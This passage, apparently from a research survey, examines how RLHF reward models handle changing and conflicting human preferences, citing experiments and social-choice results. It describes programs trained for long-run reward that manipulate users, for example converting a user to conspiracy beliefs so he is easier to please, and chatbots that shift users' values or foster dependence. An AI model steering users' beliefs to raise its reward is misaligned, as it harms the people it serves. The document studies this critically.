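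One can object that the example leaves out the facts that separate the two cases: Bob ends up with false beliefs, while Diana ends up fitter. A rule could use these facts if the description included them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that designers could record every relevant fact in a setting as varied as social media. Even if they could, someone would still have to decide that false beliefs and tiredness each disqualify a judgement.

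### Adding the state of mind to the inputs

A defender of the fixed-reward assumption can reply that Bob's reward never changed, because a single function, f(x, θ), gives conspiracy theories a value of −100 for a sceptic and 100 for a believer. Adding an input in this way solved the problem of Alice's thermostat and helped with exoskeleton wearers who walked at different speeds.

In those cases, the machine had no control over the extra input. A thermostat doesn't decide whether Alice exercises. But if it could talk her out of exercising, and she was easier to please when relaxed, a program that maximised f would do so. Bob's program does control θ, and adding up f(x, θ) gives the same total as before, so the program converts him. The enlarged function is fixed and may predict every rating Bob will ever give, but maximising its sum means accepting Bob's judgement at each moment, even after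 the program has changed what he wants.

A designer could use the enlarged function differently, for instance by applying the sceptic's values to every step, and nothing in the function favours one use over another. Carroll and colleagues proved that one can turn any rule for scoring whole histories into an ordinary problem with a single fixed reward and the same best strategies, if necessary by making the entire history an input. So a fixed reward is always available once someone has decided whose judgement counts, but they have to make that decision on other grounds.

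The enlarged function is also hard to learn from comparisons, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the values. If Bob compares options only within his current state of mind, each state has its own unknown level. If 200 is subtracted from all of the believer's values, he still prefers conspiracy theories by the same margin, but each showing earns −100 instead of 100, so the program would no longer convert him. His choices fit both versions equally well. Ratings would distinguish them only if a score of 80 meant the same to the believer as to the sceptic.

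### What a better-informed person would want

A second defence is that the believer's judgement doesn't count because it rests on false beliefs. On this view, the true reward is what Bob would want if he were better informed. Existence and stability could then both hold, because a change in his stated preferences would only move them closer to or further from a fixed target.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they learn facts or discover what they like. A program might also model people as reasoners with limited time and estimate what they would want if they thought for longer.

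They reply that informed preferences can change too. People practise an art in order to appreciate it, adopt a new way of life, or change gradually without meaning to. They also adapt to oppressive or addictive circumstances. The later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones. A violinist who becomes a farmer may know all the relevant facts both before and after, and still rank a concert and a harvest differently.

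A defender might answer that the violinist was missing something because she didn't yet know what farming is like. But if she can learn that only by farming, and farming changes what she values, then she can't become informed without changing her values. She might instead have become an equally well-informed sailor with a third set of values. There may then be several informed versions of her, and a designer who wants one target has to choose among them or average them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew to weigh the values of past, present and expected future selves. A system that learns only from past preferences gives future selves no weight. Pettigrew's proposal would include them, but someone still has to set the weights.

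There is also the practical difficulty that nobody can question the better-informed Bob. Carroll and colleagues note that the philosopher Roderick Firth required an ideal judge to be omniscient. To infer the ideal Bob's wishes from the actual Bob's answers, we have to decide which answers are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't do this from behaviour alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of maximising its user's preferences. It would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to them, and let their values develop without manipulating them. They argue that RLHF already partly works this way, because annotators judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it.

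This handles Bob's case well. An adviser who made a client believe in conspiracies because believers are easier to please would be a bad adviser, whatever the client thought afterwards. Diana's case is harder because people disagree about how far a good trainer should push. The proposal still has to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to settle that distinction collectively. If developers then train a reward model on judgements of good assistance, they again need those judgements to be stable, but graders' criteria can shift as they work.

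### A listener who has to outwit her own impulses

A program can also serve someone badly when their wants haven't changed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose considered aims and impulses conflict. For example, someone opens a music service to play calm music while she works, but she also loves a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. Her considered aims determine whether she presses play, and her impulses determine how long she listens. The service recommends whatever it expects to keep people listening longest.

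Her reward is fixed within the session, so the existence and stability parts hold. The noise part fails, because her listening time consistently overstates the singer's value. She can correct the service by refusing to play the singer, but she loses some enjoyment each time she does.

Write r(a) for the value of the singer's music to her and r(b) for the higher value of calm music. Suppose one refusal is enough to change what the service plays. If she accepts the singer every time, she gets r(a) at every step. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and r(b) from the next step on. Let γ, a number below 1, be the factor by which she discounts each further step. Refusing is then worthwhile if γ r(b) is greater than r(a). Shirali expresses this through her effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps she plans ahead. She steers the service only if

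1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 5, she has to plan more than 2 steps ahead. If the singer is worth 8, she has to plan more than 5 steps ahead, and at 9, more than 10. The better the tempting option, the more patience she needs, because refusing it gives up more reward and gains less. Users who plan far enough ahead lose only a fixed amount of reward while they correct the service, but for other users the loss keeps growing as the session continues.

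This threshold applies when the service's predictions are based mainly on people with other tastes, so it plays the singer by default. If enough users share her aim and would refuse the singer often enough, the service starts with calm music and she doesn't have to correct it.

A small button that signals disinterest can lower the threshold, provided that pressing it costs the user a little effort. Let q be the typical listening time for calm music divided by that for the singer, and let c be the cost of pressing the button. For a small enough c, the required horizon becomes

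(r(b) − q r(a) + c) / (r(b) − r(a))

With values of 10 and 8, a q of 0.5 and a cost of 1, it falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button helps because she can now make her aim clear without refusing the singer altogether.

These proofs cover idealised users who know their own rewards, facing a service that knows how each type of user behaves. They don't show how many steps ahead real listeners plan, but they suggest that a designer should give people a way to object that doesn't depend on what they consume.

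### Experiments on people who talk to AI

Experiments can test whether AI systems change what people want. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised people facing real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about values after each one. For the second dilemma, three groups talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. A fourth group read a fixed text of AI-written considerations.

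Compared with the readers, all three chat groups shifted towards personal aims and away from social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. By the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. A fixed-reward model could treat this brief shift as error, but not as independent noise, because all three groups moved in the same direction.

The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the person's rating was above 5, and for strictness if it was below 5. Forty-seven of them returned about two weeks later.

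| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Ratings of acts that people discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly. The design makes the result harder to interpret, though, because the persuasive chatbot pushed high first ratings down and low ones up. Ratings that were high or low by chance would tend to move in those directions anyway, and the change would still be there two weeks later. The neutral chats are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle of the scale, at about 5.6. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random would be a cleaner design.

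Two larger studies looked at whether using AI makes people want more of it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then talked for five minutes with one of the two, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human.

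In a second part, carried out with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days about a randomly assigned type of topic. The survey asked separately whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

| Type of conversation | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
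| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

These are stated preferences, not records of whom people later confided in, and they don't cover all of the 2,539 people who originally enrolled. Still, the difference between topics makes it unlikely that the passage of time alone explains the shift.

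The informed-preference defence is still plausible here. After the five-minute chats, people rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected, whichever partner they had wanted. They may have kept the same standard for a good listener and learned that an AI meets it better than they thought. If so, the shift should level off once people know what to expect, and last through a break from the chatbot. If daily use has created a habit, the shift should keep growing with use and weaken after a break, which the study did not include.

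Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a pattern that is harder to explain as learning. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make five versions, which ranged from one that sounded cold and formal to one that sounded warm and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday. On a 100-point scale, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet at the end of the month, users of the warm versions reported a stronger wish for future AI companionship than users of the cold ones, by 5.8 points. In a separate group who had only one conversation, warmth made no significant difference to that wish a month later.

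Across all the versions, 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while growing sadder to part from it. If people had only learned that a warm chatbot was less engaging than it first seemed, we would expect them to want it less. Reward models trained on first-session ratings, on twentieth-session ratings and on the wish for more companionship would each favour a different amount of warmth. A month with the warm versions brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health, which is a reason to doubt that the wish for more companionship is a good measure of what is good for people.

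Changes in behaviour are weaker evidence than these surveys, because a recommender changes along with its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence suggested that this was because the recommender had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and rearranged their feeds. Someone who saw only the clicks might have concluded that the campaign had changed people's tastes.

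None of these experiments tests the central prediction of Carroll and colleagues, that a program trained for long-run reward will learn to change its users. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to persuade, and Kirk and colleagues set their chatbot's warmth by hand. The closest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who compared 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. This could have come from training on people's immediate reactions or from developers wanting a friendlier product. To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of a chatbot that differ only in how far ahead they plan, assign them to users at random, and measure what the users want before and after.

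## Many raters with conflicting values, one reward

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons from many people without recording who made which comparison. Suppose each rater has a stable ranking and never makes a mistake, so the fixed-reward assumption fails only because the raters don't all share one ranking. A chatbot can answer a question with A, B or C. Sixty per cent of the raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

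| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins every majority vote, but B has the highest average win rate, and a Bradley–Terry model trained equally on all three pairs ranks B first. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. They predict that B beats A in 58% of comparisons, although the true figure is 40%. Collecting more comparisons won't correct this, because these results are already for unlimited data.

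### Why the compromise wins

The best-fitting rewards r satisfy one equation for each option x:

sum of logistic( r(x) − r(x′) ) = sum of P(x chosen over x′)

Both sums run over all the other options x′. The left side adds up the win rates the model predicts for x, and the right side adds up the actual ones. An option with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so the rewards must be in the same order as the average win rates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation back to Zermelo's work on chess.

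*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF and pointed out that ranking by average win rate is equivalent to an old voting rule, the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. B averages 1.4 points, A 1.2 and C 0.4, twice their average win rates.

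The Borda count favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason why chatbots can feel like "the safe average", in addition to any deliberate safety training. This is plausible, and one could test it by training the same chatbot on the same votes with a different voting rule.

The result also depends on which answers the raters see. If the program draws both answers in a comparison at random, and A and B are equally common, then A comes first whenever C makes up less than a fifth of the answers. Paraphrases can shift these shares, because a chatbot may word one answer in ten ways and another in two. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

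Data cleaning can change the winner too. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority choice before training. The model then ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win (Copeland's rule), which puts A first.

Raters who understand the Borda count can exploit it by lying about their preferences. If the 60% group falsely claim to like B least, the average win rates become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, so their favourite, A, wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that leaves raters little to gain from such lies.

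### The same votes with opposite averages

Whether B is a good choice depends on how strongly people feel, which the votes don't measure. The two sets of utilities below, on a scale from 0 to 1, produce the same rankings.

| Answer | Case 1: 60% group | Case 1: 40% group | Case 1: average | Case 2: 60% group | Case 2: 40% group | Case 2: average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
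| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

B is an excellent compromise in the first case, but in the second it takes away nearly all of the majority's utility and adds very little to the minority's. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank options by average utility, even with unlimited data. Averaging people's ratings would work, but only if a score of 0.9 meant the same to everyone.

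They call the underlying problem hidden context, meaning any information that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Alice's activity was hidden context for her thermostat, and a rater's identity is hidden context for most chatbots. In their example, a company asks students whether they want its college-admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather see something else. Suppose they are 80% of users and lose 0.05 utility each when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 0.9 each. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.14 but loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

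Disagreement doesn't always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted rewards rank options by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. Individual tastes then act like the noise in the standard model. The Pell Grant breaks the second condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about, say, a list of application deadlines.

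### A circle made by consistent people

Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three answers from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Each rater is consistent, unlike the soup taster whose choices ran in a circle. Each answer wins half its comparisons, so the reward model gives all three the same reward, just as it would if nobody cared which answer they got. Training on the majority verdict for each pair doesn't help, because each answer wins one contest and loses one.

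It is unclear how common such cycles are among real raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. That can't hold for every population, since raters who mostly agree won't produce a cycle however many there are. Even if every ranking of three answers is equally likely, the probability of a cycle levels off at about 9% as the number of raters grows. Cycles become more likely with more answers to compare.

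Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by not using a reward function. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head votes. In the circular example, it gives each answer a third of the time. In the first example, it always gives A, because A beats both rivals.

### How far the average can fall

In the first example, either method can choose the option with the lower average utility. RLHF chooses B, which in the second case has an average utility of 0.46 when 0.96 was available, a ratio of 2.1. Nash learning chooses A, which in the first case has an average utility of 0.60 when 0.94 was available, a ratio of 1.6. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the largest such ratio over all possible populations a method's distortion.

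They assume that people make random errors, which helps, because a person who wavers between two answers probably has only a weak preference. Each user has utilities u between 0 and 1 and chooses x over x′ with probability

logistic( β (u(x) − u(x′)) )

A larger β means fewer errors. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

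when there are many options. Nash learning achieves exactly this. For RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, Gölz and colleagues proved an upper limit equal to the square of this number.

| β | How often people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
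| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for RLHF lies between the last two columns. For large β, it is at least about β, which is twice the figure for Nash learning.

The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens out, so a very strong preference shifts the votes barely more than a fairly strong one. Suppose β is 5, 32% of users value one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0, and the other 68% value the special answer at 0 and the rest at 0.2. Every pair of answers then splits the votes evenly, so a program can find the special answer only by luck, even though the special answer's average utility is 0.32, compared with 0.14 for any other.

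With the usual penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour, RLHF can do much worse, with distortion that can grow exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the chatbot almost never gives and that the penalty prevents it from adopting. The rewards for its two realistic answers therefore depend on how each does against the unavailable one, and their order can be badly wrong. This happens only when the answers raters compare differ greatly from those the chatbot normally gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, as they roughly do when raters compare samples of the chatbot's own replies.

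Losses under real preferences may also be much smaller than in the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) treats 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulates one error-free comparison per person. Without errors β is infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee, but the measured losses were modest. The paper calculates distortion separately for six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, and records the worst group's distortion in each run. Every method had to stay fairly close to an even mix of the four coffees, so none could choose the same coffee every time.

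| Method | Average distortion for the worst group |
| --- | --- |
| A mix chosen for each person's groups | 1.08 |
| Coffee served at random | 1.12 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but left several groups worse off than random service did. The first method, which Brodkey and colleagues devised, avoids this by serving different mixes to different groups. They chose the groups by judgement after looking at a separate sample of the ratings, and deliberately included some with unusual tastes, so the method's advantage may be smaller for groups chosen without that knowledge.

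### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single number. In the simplest version, each answer has a mean μ and a spread s, and

P(x chosen over x′) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(x′)) / √(s(x)² + s(x′)²) )

This is Thurstone's law with unequal spreads, which Thurstone expected to be more useful than the simple version. It fits the first example almost perfectly. If A has a mean of 11 and a spread of 40, B has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2, and C has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.2, the model predicts that A beats B 60% of the time and C 61% of the time, and that B almost always beats C. A's large spread is a sign that raters disagree about it.

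A developer can then decide how much risk to accept. Ranking the answers by their mean puts A first. A cautious developer might instead rank them by the value each has a 99% chance of exceeding, which puts B first.

The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot replies and others the more harmless. The hidden context was the instruction each rater followed. They trained several reward models and checked them on pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

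| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Correct about helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, ranked cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model in the table spreads its probability over a fixed list of values. Another version uses a bell curve instead, and the cautious ranking reduced its rate from 30.5% to 20.3%. Both distributional models did worse than the standard one when the researchers ranked replies by the mean, so the improvement comes from the cautious ranking. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on these rewards, so the table shows only which replies such training would encourage.

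Caution works well against jailbreaks because a reply that is helpful by one standard and dangerous by another is usually one to avoid. It works badly for the Pell Grant, which a cautious chatbot would probably also leave out because students disagree sharply about whether they want to hear about it. A developer can use the spread to locate disagreements, but someone still has to find out who disagrees and why.

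### Gaussian processes that model each person

If the program knows who gave each answer, it can take the person as an input. The simplest approach fits a separate Gaussian process to each person, but this wastes data when tastes overlap. Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, build everyone's reward function from the same few parts. For person u,

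f_u(x) = w_u1 h₁(x) + w_u2 h₂(x) + …

Everyone shares the functions h₁, h₂ and so on, which are Gaussian processes, but each person has their own weights w. With sushi, one shared function might describe how rich a piece is. Its weight is positive for someone who loves fatty tuna and negative for someone who avoids it. Both people's answers help the program learn which kinds are rich, though each person still has a single ranking.

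The researchers tested the model on simulated data and four real datasets, with 100 users in each and 15 to 30 training comparisons per user. The table gives the percentage of new comparisons that each version predicted wrongly.

| Data | Separate models | Shared functions | Shared functions and user descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | 22.6 | 18.0 | 16.2 |
| Sushi | 18.7 | 16.3 | 17.1 |
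| Films | 21.7 | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| UK election, 2010 | 30.0 | 12.3 | 19.9 |
| Metals in Swiss soil | 18.1 | 15.3 | 15.9 |

Sharing helped on every dataset, although only the sushi and film data record individual people's tastes. Using descriptions of the users made predictions worse on all the real data, because people with similar descriptions didn't have similar preferences. A rival method, which learns a full model for each user starting from a common prior, did about as well on most of the datasets and much better on the election data, where its error rate was 7.7%.

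Houlsby and colleagues also let the program choose its questions, picking the pairs on which the still-plausible functions disagree most. With up to 1,000 sushi raters and ten extra questions each, the shared model's error was 14.4% when it chose the questions this way and 17.6% when it picked them at random. Separate models that chose their own questions had an error of 17.9%, so on these data sharing answers between people reduced error about as much as choosing better questions did.

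Their study didn't include a single reward for everyone, so it doesn't directly test commonality. Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Scalable Bayesian preference learning for crowds*, ran that comparison. Their model adds a consensus function t to the shared parts:

f_u(x) = t(x) + w_u1 v₁(x) + w_u2 v₂(x) + …

Predictions for a person who has given few answers are close to the consensus, and they move away from it as the person gives more answers. The table gives the percentage of sushi comparisons that each model predicted correctly.

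| People, kinds of sushi, comparisons per person | One reward for everyone | Separate models | Consensus plus departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 10, 5 | 65 | 67 | 71 |
| 100, 10, 20 | 65 | 83 | 84 |
| 5,000, 100, 10 | 65 | 75 | 76 |

The first column is strong evidence against commonality in this case. With four times as many answers from each person, the single reward was still right only 65% of the time, while the other models improved by 13 points or more. Most of the single reward's remaining errors came from differences in taste, which a larger dataset can't average out.

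Assuming that raters share one reward works better for arguments from online debates. In that dataset, 1,442 people judged which of two arguments was more convincing, and the models predicted judgements of arguments that weren't in their training data. The single-reward model correctly predicted 71% of individual judgements and 77% of consensus judgements, while the new model predicted 72% and 79%. Simpson and Gurevych also tried a method that gives each rater an accuracy level and treats all disagreement as error. It predicted 75% of consensus judgements, which was worse than simply pooling the answers. The new model may have gained so little because people agree more about arguments than about sushi, or because it had too few answers per person (about 11 on average) to learn how they differ.

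### Preference archetypes

Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, assume that answers come from a small number of typical outlooks, which they call archetypes. In designing a chemical plant, one archetype might care mainly about profit and another about pollution. Each archetype k has its own utility function U_k and is behind a share η_k of the answers, so

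P(x chosen over x′) = sum over k of η_k Φ( (U_k(x) − U_k(x′)) / (√2 σ) )

Two archetypes with shares of 60% and 40% can reproduce the votes in the first example, and three with equal shares can reproduce the Condorcet cycle. We don't need to know the number of archetypes in advance, because the model starts with more archetypes than necessary and shrinks the shares of those the data don't support. Since the model assigns an archetype to each answer, the archetypes can represent different people or one person whose priorities change.

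The program can ask questions that reveal which archetype is active, questions that refine its estimate of one archetype's priorities, or a mixture of the two. In tests on two standard mathematical problems and 10,000 simulated designs for a plastics plant, the mixture generally worked best. In the comparison that Dubey and colleagues highlight, the mixture's final regret was 0.282, compared with 0.697 for an earlier method that assumes a single utility function. When the simulated chooser had only one utility function, the earlier method did better. In the plastics test, the program's estimates of the archetypes' shares were close to the true values of 40%, 35% and 25%, but slightly too low for the smallest.

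All the choosers in these tests were simulated and followed the archetype model, so the results are not yet evidence of whether real people fall into a few types. Simpson and Gurevych's model assumes less, since it lets two people share a taste in one kind of sushi and differ on the rest.

### Predicting each person still leaves a choice for everyone

These models largely solve the prediction problem when there are enough answers per person. Prediction is all a music service needs, because it can play different songs to different people. In the first example, a chatbot that recognised the two groups could give A to one and B to the other, and everyone would get their favourite. But sometimes one choice has to serve everyone, as when a town builds a chemical plant or a company needs a single policy on which medical questions its chatbot will answer.

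A natural rule is to average the individual reward functions and choose the option with the highest average. Dubey and colleagues do this, weighting each archetype by its share of the answers. But the rule gives more influence to people who answer more questions, and it averages rewards that aren't comparable between people. Suppose Ann picks A over B 95% of the time and Ben picks B over A 70% of the time. With the same noise level for both, the comparison formula puts A ahead by 1.64 for Ann and B ahead by 0.52 for Ben, so A wins on average. But comparisons alone can't show whether a rater is consistent because of a strong preference or because of careful answering. Ann may simply be a more careful rater, while Ben, who clicks hastily, may care much more about the outcome.

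The average may also be the wrong target. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first option higher. If each rater makes only one comparison, the data can't show whether people are all indifferent or split into two opposed groups. Two comparisons per rater can reveal the split under fairly mild conditions, so recording which rater gave each answer makes fairer rules possible.

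*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) first learns a reward function for each annotator as a weighted mix of shared reward functions, much as Houlsby and colleagues do, and then applies a separate voting rule to pick one winner. No voting rule has every desirable property, so the designers still have to choose one. They can state and defend that choice openly, whereas in ordinary RLHF it follows from using the Bradley–Terry formula.

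### The case for one reward when raters share a rubric

One reward is easier to defend when raters apply an agreed rubric, a written set of criteria for judging answers. A chemistry examiner, for example, marks answers against a marking scheme rather than by personal preference. If two examiners give the same script 6 and 8, at least one has departed from the scheme, and averaging their marks is a sensible way to reduce the error. Similarly, raters who want different things from a chatbot can still agree on whether a reply contains a false date.

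The jailbreak experiment gives some support to this defence. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of variation in value that their bell-curve model attributed to the reply rather than to hidden context. The share was 89% when all raters judged helpfulness, 77% when all judged harmlessness, and 53% for the combined data. Their other version gave lower figures in the same order (63%, 53% and 41%). Having all raters use one criterion thus removed much of the apparent disagreement, though some remained within each criterion.

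A developer can check whether raters share a standard by asking each rater two related questions. In the first example, A beats B and C 60% of the time each. If these figures come from two groups with different values, 60% of raters will choose A both times and the rest will never choose it. If everyone shares a standard and makes independent errors, 36% will choose A both times, 48% will choose it once, and 16% will never choose it. The pooled win rates are the same in both cases, so the developer needs to know which answers came from the same person.

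A rubric moves the conflict earlier, to when people decide what the rubric should contain. Halpern and colleagues point out that constitutional AI, which trains a chatbot on written principles, likewise requires someone to combine different people's principles and settle the conflicts between them. People may also need to revise the criteria as graders see new kinds of output. Still, people can read and challenge a rubric before anyone trains on it. A rubric for the college-admissions chatbot could require the chatbot to tell every student about the Pell Grant. High-income raters could then mark a reply that mentions the grant as correct, even though they have no use for the information themselves.
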